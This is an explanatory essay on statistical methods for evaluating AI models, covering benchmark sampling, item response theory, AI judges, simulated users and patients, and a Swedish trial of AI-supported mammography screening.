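The new versions also have to be as difficult as the old ones. The 2025 benchmark paper *GSM-Symbolic* presented 50 versions of each of 100 school maths problems. All 25 models tested seemed to do worse on the new versions, and the paper interpreted this as a sign of limited reasoning. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers, which explained the result for four of the eight.

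Templates can separate the effect of language from the difficulty of the questions. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Smart and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 100 maths templates in 15 languages, with 20 versions of each template per language, for a total of 30,000 items. Native speakers translated the templates with help from language models and adapted currencies and units. The researchers estimate that a model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) does about as well in Marathi as one with 10 billion does in English.

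Enevoldsen and colleagues could also predict a model's score in a language they had not tested, with a typical error of 6 percentage points. Results from ten templates in that language reduced the error to about 4 points. An evaluator who can't run a full test in every language can therefore get a useful estimate from a small one, at least for school maths.

### New and refreshed items

Evaluators can also collect new cases as they appear. *LiveMedBench* (2026) gathers clinical cases from online medical communities every week to test models on cases published after their training data ended. Of 38 models, 84% did worse on the newer cases. This would be expected if the models had seen some of the older cases in training, although the newer cases may also be harder.

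Refreshing a medical benchmark still takes expert work, and the effort is closer to that of preparing a clinical examination than a news quiz. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) build *LiveClin* from recent case reports and update it twice a year. It has 6,605 questions from 1,407 reports, and 239 physicians helped make it.

### Stratified sampling

In stratified sampling, evaluators divide the available items into groups and draw a set number from each. If a collection has 9,500 questions about adults and 500 about children, a random sample of 400 would contain roughly 20 questions about children. A stratified sample could contain 200 of each, which would give a much more precise score for children without adding questions.

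In *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation*, El Kady, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) drew a stratified sample of 2,000 questions from the 58,492 in BBQ, a test of social bias. They took 180 to 184 questions from each of 11 categories, such as age, disability and religion. A medical school could sample its manikins this way only if it already owned enough of each kind.

### Adaptive selection

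An adaptive test chooses each item according to how well the model has done so far. Educational tests have long used this approach, because very easy and very hard questions reveal little about most students. It depends on item response theory, which estimates a test-taker's ability and the difficulty of each item on the same scale:

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

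Discrimination is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The amount an item reveals about ability is called its information:

information = discrimination² × p × (1 − p)

where p is the chance of a right answer. Suppose an item has a discrimination of 1. If its difficulty matches the model's ability, p is 0.5 and the information is 0.25. If it is three units too hard, p is about 0.05 and the information is about 0.045. It would take five or six such items to reveal as much as one well-matched item.

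Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, estimated the difficulty and discrimination of items in six benchmarks from the results of 102 models. To test a new model, their program repeatedly gave it the most informative item and updated its ability estimate. On MMLU, this method gave steadier results than random sampling while using a fiftieth as many items, and its results better predicted how models would rank on a related test. The experiments followed models during training, when their ability changes quickly and a fixed set of items soon becomes too easy.

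Adaptive selection reduces the number of items needed for a single score, but does little to reveal differences between subgroups. The formula gives two models of equal ability the same chance of answering each item correctly, even if one is weak on dialect and the other on chemistry. Hofmann and colleagues also tried estimating several abilities at once, but the results were worse. An evaluator who cares about dialect could run a separate adaptive test on dialect questions.

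### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

Whether evaluators need to worry about their choice of items depends on what they want the score to describe. The full NIST report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), names the two meanings described earlier. Benchmark accuracy is accuracy on the fixed set of items, and generalised accuracy is accuracy across the whole population from which those items are assumed to be drawn.

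Suppose a model answers 170 of 200 questions correctly and gives the same answers every time. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 85%, with no margin of error. If evaluators drew the questions at random from a much larger population, the margin for its generalised accuracy is:

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) = 0.049

The model would therefore probably score between 80% and 90% on the whole population. Running the same 200 questions again would not narrow this range. Halving it would take about 800 questions.

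Benchmark accuracy is enough for a company that plans to use a model for exactly those 200 tasks, but most buyers want to know how the model will do on tasks that nobody has tested yet. NIST compared 22 models and found that, on a set of difficult science questions, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. In each of these pairs, the higher-scoring model was better on that set but might not be better on another set of the same kind.

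Keller and colleagues recommend a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each AI model. If the statistical model's assumptions hold, it gives narrower margins of error than a simple average. It can also separate variation between questions from variation between repeated runs of the same question. In NIST's results, the AI models averaged about 83% both on questions about tables of data and on questions about logical fallacies. On the table questions, they were more consistent when a question was repeated, but their results varied more from one question to the next. Adding questions would therefore help most with the table task, while repeated runs would be more useful for the fallacy task.

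Different versions of one template count for less than the same number of separate questions. Their effect on precision is:

variance of score = template variance / templates + version variance / (templates × versions)

Suppose a model scores 85% and four-fifths of the variation in its results comes from the template. With 100 templates and one version of each, the margin of error is 7.0 points. Using twenty versions of each, for 2,000 questions in total, reduces it only to 6.3 points, whereas 2,000 unrelated questions would reduce it to 1.6.

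### Reweighting for a different mix of users

If a benchmark reports its subgroups separately, buyers can recalculate the overall score for their own users. Take the model from the earlier example that answers 94% of questions about adults correctly and 60% of those about children:

score = 94 − 34 × share of children's questions

The same model scores 92.3% when children's questions make up 5% of use and 83.8% when they make up 30%. A rival that scores 92% on children's and other questions alike would be the better choice when children's questions make up more than about 6% of use.

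Reweighting does not add evidence. If the children's score comes from 50 questions and the adults' from 950, giving the children's score more weight makes the overall score less certain. The overall margin of error is about 1.6 points when the children's score has a weight of 5% and 4.2 points at 30%.

*Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for reweighting results from LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The paper analyses 135,634 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. About 30% of the prompts were about programming and software, so the overall ranking gave a lot of weight to developers' needs. More than 1,000 prompts were simple greetings, and voters chose a winner for 79% of them even though the answers often hardly differed.

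In most categories, the models ranked in roughly the same order as on the full set, but in some they did not. For data processing and analysis, the correlation with the overall ranking was 0.60. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for that category. A company that wanted a model to process data could therefore have made a poor choice by following the overall ranking. In mathematics, minimax-m1 ranked first, although it was 19th overall.

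The tool cannot correct the votes. When one answer to a maths problem was right and the other wrong, voters preferred the right one only 74% of the time. Giving more weight to maths would favour answers that people liked, including some that were wrong.

### Finding out what to vary

Evaluators with a limited budget can add items, reword the instructions, use more judges or repeat the test. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimates which of these would help most, using generalizability theory, the method described earlier for clinical examinations. The table shows how much each source of variation contributed to the uncertainty of the average score on MMLU and on a small sample from AILuminate.

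| Source of uncertainty | MMLU | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 80% | 21% |
| Judges, including how they react to particular items and prompts | No judges | 73% |
| Models tested, including how they react to particular items | 17% | Not separated |
| Wording of the instructions | 3% | Under 0.5% |

MMLU has an answer key, so nobody has to judge the responses, and most of the uncertainty comes from which questions the test includes. AILuminate has no answer key, so three AI judges rated the responses. About 94% were safe, and the judges disagreed mainly about borderline cases. Adding judges would reduce the uncertainty more than adding prompts, although [averaging several judges](#) cannot remove a mistake they all share.

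The small effect of wording on MMLU does not contradict the larger effects found with patients' descriptions, because Messing changed only the instructions around each question. But one version of the instructions failed to ask for a letter as the answer, and many responses broke off early. Counting those incomplete responses as wrong would have raised the share of uncertainty due to wording from 3% to 70%.

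A small pilot can show how best to use the remaining model calls. For MMLU, Messing started with 30 questions from a pool of 200. The pilot indicated that the next step was to add questions, and to vary the instructions only after using up the pool. Asking each question three times instead gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error for the same number of model calls. Using each question once worked well until the questions ran out. When more calls were available, varying the instructions as well roughly halved the remaining error.

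The gains were smaller for AILuminate, where replacing some items with extra judges at the same cost reduced the standard error by only 9%. Using three judges and three sets of instructions reduced it by 49%, but cost nine times as much. Repeating every combination eight times cost 120 times as much as the original design and reduced the error by only another 5%. MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, funded the work.

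These percentages apply to the models, judges and items that Messing tested, so other evaluators would need their own pilots. A pilot also can't detect a missing subgroup.

### When a shorter benchmark changes the conclusion

Evaluators who test a model repeatedly often shorten the benchmark to save money. El Kady and colleagues examined the risks of doing this with three models on BBQ and BBQ-V, a version of BBQ with images. They cut each set of about 2,000 questions in stages to about an eighth of its size, keeping the categories balanced. At half size and at the smallest size, they tried five different selections of questions.

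With half the questions, average accuracy stayed within 1.3 percentage points of the full result for every model. At the smallest size, the average was still fairly close, but individual selections differed more. For one model on BBQ-V, the standard deviation between selections rose from 0.8 to 2.9 points. Results varied more between selections at the smallest size in all 18 comparisons, which covered three measures, three models and two benchmarks.

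The problem is worse for subgroups. A set of 2,000 questions has about 182 for each of BBQ's 11 categories, and an eighth of the set has about 23. If a model scores 90% in a category, the margin of error is about 4 points with 182 questions and 12 points with 23. A model could seem to do much worse on questions about disability than on questions about religion simply because of which questions remained.

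In the same study, El Kady and colleagues compressed a model called Gemma by storing its parameters less precisely, and its overall accuracy on BBQ fell by 7 points. Accuracy hardly changed on questions that gave too little information to identify the person in question, but it fell by 14.4 points on questions that gave enough. Compression caused this difference, not shortening the benchmark, but an evaluator could miss it if the shorter set had too few questions of either kind. El Kady and colleagues recommend fixing and checking the shorter set in advance, and using the full benchmark for final claims.

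## Limits on varied and sampled benchmarks

A careful sample from a collection of questions can represent only that collection. A random draw from exam papers, for example, shows how a model does on exam papers. To estimate generalised accuracy for real use, evaluators need a sampling frame, which is a list or description of that use from which they can draw items with known probabilities. Pollsters have lists of addresses and telephone numbers for this purpose, but nobody has a list of everything people ask AI models.

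### Benchmarks without a sampling frame

According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, 27.0% of them used convenience sampling, taking items already to hand, while only 17.1% used random or stratified sampling. Convenient items can have features that real tasks lack. For example, AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with, unlike the amounts on a customer's invoice.

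The mismatch with real use can be large. *Trace2Eval* (2026) compares SWE-bench, a family of tests in which AI agents repair software, with records of what people asked coding agents to do. Every SWE-bench task involved programming, but only 53.1% of the real requests did. Adding another thousand software repairs to SWE-bench would make the score more precise but would not cover the other kinds of request.

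Safety benchmarks also differ from ordinary use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares two of them, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a text similarity scale where 1 means essentially the same text, benchmark prompts averaged 0.18 with one another and 0.06 with the real queries. Some of this difference is deliberate, since most users aren't attackers. A comparison with real attacks would be more useful, but the paper reports no known large public collection of them.

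#### Sampling from usage logs

A company that already runs a model can use its logs as a sampling frame, because it has a complete list of last month's conversations and can give each one a known chance of selection. *Trace2Eval* shows that tests chosen from logs can match real use closely, since programming made up 53.2% of its candidate tasks.

Some uses may not need constant resampling. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) proves that an old benchmark can still give accurate results when a few common requests make up most of the use. It cites research in which more than 30% of ChatGPT prompts fell into one of 66 tasks. But up to 70% fell outside those tasks, and evaluators need fresh random samples where requests are that varied.

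Logs help only if the company samples them properly. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, point out that a complaint, an automatic flag or a reviewer's attention often decides which conversations a person grades. Suppose a model fails in 10% of conversations, and failed conversations are twice as likely as others to reach a grader. The failure rate among graded conversations will then be about:

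(0.10 × 2) / (0.10 × 2 + 0.90 × 1) = 18%

With 1,000 graded conversations, the margin of error is 2.4 points. With 10,000 it is 0.8 points, so the company becomes more confident in the wrong figure. Kawano and colleagues found the same pattern when they sampled real conversations in which users had rated every response. They picked rejected responses at about twice the rate of others, and drawing a larger sample did not remove the bias.

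If the company knows the selection probabilities, it can correct the bias by weighting each conversation by 1 divided by its chance of selection. In the example, each failed conversation would count half as much as a successful one. When complaints determine the selection, nobody knows the probabilities, and the company can't estimate them from the graded conversations alone.

Users also adapt to the model they have. In an invented example from *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026), two models succeed at 90% of routine writing tasks, but the weaker one succeeds at only 30% of difficult tasks and the stronger one at 70%. People notice, and by their second message users of the stronger model ask for something difficult eight times in nine, while users of the weaker model do so once in nine. The success rates on that message are:

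stronger model: 0.9 × 1/9 + 0.7 × 8/9 = 72%

weaker model: 0.9 × 8/9 + 0.3 × 1/9 = 83%

The weaker model succeeds more often because people have stopped asking it to do difficult things. Giving both models the same requests removes this distortion, but evaluators still have to decide whose requests to use.

Random sampling can also miss rare dangers. If a dangerous situation arises once in 10,000 conversations, a random sample of 2,000 has an 82% chance of missing it. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (2026) therefore recommends combining logs with incident reports and risks that experts have identified. Evaluators can include as many of these cases as they like, provided they report them separately or weight them by how often they occur.

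#### Privacy and small groups

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, so a company can't simply publish a sample of its logs. If it grades them privately, outsiders can't check the results. Medical researchers already compromise by restricting access. *DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well models explain aftercare to patients leaving hospital, draws on real hospital records. Anyone who wants the cases must complete training and sign a data-use agreement.

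Even a proper sample may contain few conversations from a small group. Kawano and colleagues deal with this by combining each group's own result with a prediction based on the other groups:

estimate = w × group's own result + (1 − w) × prediction

w = variance between groups / (variance between groups + sampling variance)

In both datasets, combining each group's own result with a prediction gave more accurate estimates than using the group's result alone. But the method can hide an unusual group. Suppose groups typically differ from their predictions by 5 percentage points and a small group's result has a standard error of 10. Then w, the weight on the group's own result, is 25 / (25 + 100) = 0.2. If the model scores 60% with that group and the prediction is 80%, the combined estimate is 76%. If the group really is that different, evaluators need more conversations from it to estimate its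 result accurately.

### Perturbations that change the right answer

Rewriting a question can accidentally change its answer. Suppose a question asks how many pencils a shop has left, and the answer is 26. Mentioning that the shop also has 5 pens doesn't change the answer, but mentioning 5 more loose pencils makes it 31. In medicine the change can be less obvious. If a patient with abdominal pain is changed from a young man to a young woman, who might be pregnant, the list of likely causes changes too, so a model may be right to change its advice.

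A program can recalculate the answer for a mathematical template. Most medical and safety questions need a person to check the rewrites, as physicians did in Gourabathina and colleagues' study. If experts decide that a rewrite has a new answer, evaluators can keep it as a separate item and mark it against that answer.

Checking a random sample of rewrites can at least show how much bad ones might lower a model's score. Suppose experts check 200 rewrites and find that 10, or 5%, have a different correct answer from the original. Allowing for chance, the true share is probably between 2% and 8%. Bad rewrites could then explain a 6-point drop in the model's score, but not a 15-point drop. This check matters more as more benchmark questions are written automatically, and *Measuring what Matters* reports that 47.5% of the benchmarks it reviewed already included synthetic examples.

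### Comparing scores over time

If evaluators replace the items every year, a higher score may mean a better model or an easier test. School examiners solve the same problem with anchor items, which appear unchanged in the old and new tests. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) recommends the same approach for AI. The statistical model holds the anchors' difficulty constant, which puts both tests on one scale.

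Suppose an older model scored 75% on last year's test, and a newer one scores 70% on this year's new questions. The newer model looks worse. But on the anchors, the older model scored 60% and the newer one 80%. If the anchors are all equally difficult and have a discrimination of 1 in the item response formula, the difference in ability is:

ln(0.80 / 0.20) − ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 1.39 − 0.41 = 0.98

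The newer model's 70% on the new questions is ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.85 in log-odds. The older model would be 0.98 lower, at −0.13, or a score of about 47%. The newer model is therefore a good deal better than the older one, and the new questions are harder.

Anchors have to stay the same for years, so they are the items most likely to leak into training data. If the newer model had memorised some of them and would otherwise have scored 70% on the anchors, correcting for this would raise the older model's estimated score on the new questions from 47% to 60% and remove more than half of the apparent improvement. Evaluators can keep the anchors secret and check whether any has become suspiciously easy.

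An anchor can also favour one group of test-takers over equally able members of another. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of methods for detecting items with this bias, warns that a badly chosen anchor can hide real differences in some items and create false ones in others. Using more anchors links the tests more precisely, but also makes it more likely that one of them is biased.

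AI evaluators, unlike school examiners, can give every model every question. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that the models can then link the tests. An evaluator can check whether this year's questions are harder by running last year's model on them, as long as its developer still offers it. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had to rule out Claude Sonnet 3.5 for their experiments in *Lost in Simulation* because Anthropic had retired it.

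Reliably linking two versions of a benchmark takes more models than evaluators often use. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) examines two versions of a test, made by the evaluator METR, of how long a task AI agents can complete. Only seven systems had been tested on both. The paper estimates that 23 to 31 would be needed to detect a 10% departure from the expected relationship between the versions.

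Anchors can also make it possible to extend a test as models improve. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026), a program writes new items when a model falls outside the range of the existing ones. It searches for items that the model gets right about half the time, then places them on the original scale by giving them to a reference group of models.

Small gaps between models remain hard to interpret even on one scale. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) rescored five benchmarks using items with little bias towards any model family. The overall rankings stayed stable. But on four of the five benchmarks, pairs of models from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other swapped places more often than when items were selected at random.

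### Simulated users

A simulated user is the closest AI counterpart to a manikin. It takes the place of a person, responds to what the performer does and has a default manner. An evaluator can change that manner by editing a few sentences, but the change may be superficial, like putting a wig on a male manikin.

Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated users with real ones on τ-Bench, which tests how an AI agent serves customers of an online shop. The agent succeeds if it makes exactly the right changes to the shop's records and gives the customer all the necessary information. The agent was GPT-4o throughout.

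The researchers first ran each of the test's 115 retail tasks five times, with GPT-4o playing both agent and customer. They then chose 18 tasks, three at each level of success from 0 out of 5 to 5 out of 5. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria attempted four tasks each. The American participants were either white speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Most groups had about 40 people.

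To measure how well the simulation matched people, the researchers compared success rates at each level of difficulty:

mismatch = sum of (share of attempts × absolute difference between human and simulated success)

| Participants | Tasks completed | Mismatch, in points |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
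| US, Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The 11-point gap between the two American dialect groups remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among older people, although that comparison included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. The differences between countries were not significant.

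Because of how the researchers chose the tasks, the success rate with simulated users averaged exactly 50%. That is almost the same as the rate for speakers of Standard American English, but their mismatch of 11.7 points shows that errors in opposite directions were cancelling out. A developer who compared only these two averages might have thought the simulation accurate. For speakers of African American Vernacular English, the simulated average was about 11 points too high.

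Part of the mismatch comes from chance. The agent has a 17% chance of failing five times in a row on a task it completes 30% of the time, so some tasks in the hardest group were probably easier than they looked. American participants completed 30.8% of the tasks in that group. Small groups also add noise. With 40 people attempting four tasks each, there are only about 27 attempts at each level, so even a perfect simulator would show a mismatch of roughly 6 to 8 points. The figures for India, Kenya and Nigeria are therefore too close to rank. Neither problem explains the gap in success rates between the dialect groups, who attempted tasks from the same set of 18.

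The study can't separate the effects of dialect from those of race, because the researchers selected participants on both. They tested only GPT-4o, so the study also doesn't show whether a newer agent would have a smaller gap.

The choice of simulator also affected the results. On all 115 retail tasks, with GPT-4o still as the agent, the success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. On a leaderboard, that 9-point difference could easily be mistaken for an improvement in the agent.

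Simulated customers also used polite phrases in 39.2% of their messages, compared with 19.9% for people, and asked questions about twice as often. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people to see who was responsible. The agent alone caused 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but 24.5% of those with people, who more often misunderstood or left something out. A developer who relied on the simulation might spend time correcting the agent's mistakes when many customers needed it to ask clearer questions.

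Telling the simulator to be less polite reduced the mismatch for some of the worst-matched groups. Seshadri and colleagues recommend using several simulators and checking them against a varied group of people. The check against people is essential because several simulators can share the same default manner.

#### Simulated patients

Studies of simulated patients have found similar problems. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models as patients with depression, using two methods of instruction. The simulated patients recovered too fast: they began to move on from describing their problems by about the third message, whereas more than 40% of the human messages still described problems throughout the first 16. They also varied less from one another than the human patients did. The method of instruction affected realism more than model size did, so an evaluator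 can't fix the problem just by using a larger model.

Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, gave ten models the doctors' side of 21 recorded conversations about breathing problems. The people playing the patients had averaged 12.9 words per reply, while the models averaged between 11.8 and 89.7. All the models used fewer fillers and hesitations than the people did. No model was the most lifelike on every measure.

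In both studies, privacy kept the researchers from using real consultations. Hoang and colleagues compared their simulations with acted and crowd-sourced conversations, and Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues used people acting as patients. Even a simulator that matched these conversations perfectly would miss any features of real consultations that they lack.

In *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026) report a similar loss of variety in simulated survey respondents, which can match a population's average answer while giving too few extreme ones. They want anyone who claims that a simulation is accurate to show that it is accurate for each subgroup. Some of the researchers work for a company in this business, which makes their call for tougher checks more credible.

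Simulated patients can still help find faults before real patients are involved. Jang and colleagues created 320 of them for *DischargeBench*, varying their personality, education, memory and understanding of health. Anxious and distrustful patients understood less from all eight models tested. With the best model, the simulated patients scored 0.72 out of 1 for comprehension. The researchers present the test as a screening step, so its results can help decide whether to improve a model or try it with people.

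### Why more items cannot outweigh a single judge

When AI judges score the replies, adding items runs into a different limit. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 scores that nine AI judges gave to replies from dozens of systems, each a model with a particular set of instructions. He used generalizability theory, with the systems in the place of examination candidates:

reliability = S / (S + SI / items + SJ / judges + R / (items × judges))

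S is the variance between systems. SI is the variance that arises because some systems do better on particular items, and SJ is the variance that arises because judges favour particular systems. R is everything else, including random error. With one judge and an unlimited number of items, the terms with items in the denominator vanish, which leaves:

ceiling = S / (S + SJ)

If a judge favours one model's style, adding more questions won't remove that bias from the scores. Suppose the variance between models (S) is 1 and the model-by-judge variance (SJ) is 0.25. However many questions are used, reliability can't exceed 1 / 1.25 = 0.80 with one judge or 1 / 1.125 = 0.89 with two. In clinical examinations, by contrast, cases add far more error than examiners do.

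Anand estimated the ceiling for items from three well-known benchmarks and for a set he had chosen because it separated strong systems from weak ones. The judges scored each reply from 0 to 5.

| Items | Ceiling with one of six current judges | Ceiling with one of all nine judges |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Anand's selected items | 0.93 | 0.75 |

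The three extra judges included an old model and a deliberately weak one, so the column for current judges better reflects present practice. Most of the ceilings in that column are high enough for many purposes. On MT-Bench, though, reaching a reliability of 0.8 with 30 items would require five judges, and a single judge would fall just short of 0.8 however many items were used.

Changing what judges are asked can raise the ceiling more than adding judges. When Anand asked which of two replies was better, the ceiling rose to 0.986. This experiment had only 11 systems and four judges, but even the bottom of its margin of error, 0.934, was above every ceiling for scores on a scale.

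Pairwise comparison can favour the reply shown first. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply came first than when it came second. Evaluators can cancel the average effect by showing each pair in both orders, but they still need many items. With one judge and 500 items, Anand could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points in the share of wins.

Asking which reply is better also doesn't show whether either one is good enough, which patients and other users need to know. Both replies could be unsafe for a person with an eating disorder, and the judge would still have to pick a winner. To find out whether a model is good enough, evaluators have to score it against a standard, preferably with several judges and detailed marking instructions.

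### What testing on real patients adds

A large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening shows what evaluators can learn without a simulated patient or an AI judge. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results for about 106,000 women. For half of them, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. For the other half, an AI system scored each mammogram and helped radiologists find suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest score, and one read the rest.

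The trial counted interval cancers, which are missed at screening and diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Stored images with later diagnoses attached can show whether an AI would have flagged such cancers, but not what radiologists would have done with its advice. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) presents the main results alongside the trial's earlier findings on detection. In *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, Hall (2026) gives the figures for women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are harder to see.

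| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Sensitivity in extremely dense breasts | 71.1% | 60.0% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity here depends on both kinds of cancer:

sensitivity = found at screening / (found at screening + interval cancers)

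With AI, sensitivity is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%. Most of the improvement comes from the extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 found at screening, since interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000. That fall could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of more than 18%, which is within the 20% limit set in advance. Some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

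The gain in sensitivity was consistent across ages and breast densities. It held for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. The trial included only about 780 cancers, and each age group had far fewer, so a moderate difference between groups could have gone unnoticed. The researchers had no data on race or ethnicity, so they could not do the kind of check that exposed the problem with pulse oximeters.

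The trial was also slow. Women joined between April 2021 and December 2022, and the researchers then had to wait for interval cancers to appear. They published the results in January 2026, almost five years after the trial began. By then the AI had a newer version. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the two versions on stored Norwegian mammograms. The trial's version gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. The newer version did no better on interval cancers, as both gave about 45% of them the highest score.

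Testing an AI system on stored images is a quick way to check that an update hasn't made it worse, but it can miss changes in the clinic. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography system on 115,973 stored cases from Britain's National Health Service. The system found more cancers than the first radiologist had, with no systematic differences between demographic groups. The researchers also ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, less than a tenth of the number in the Swedish trial, without affecting patients' care. The new data differed enough from the stored cases that they had to recalibrate the threshold for flagging a mammogram.
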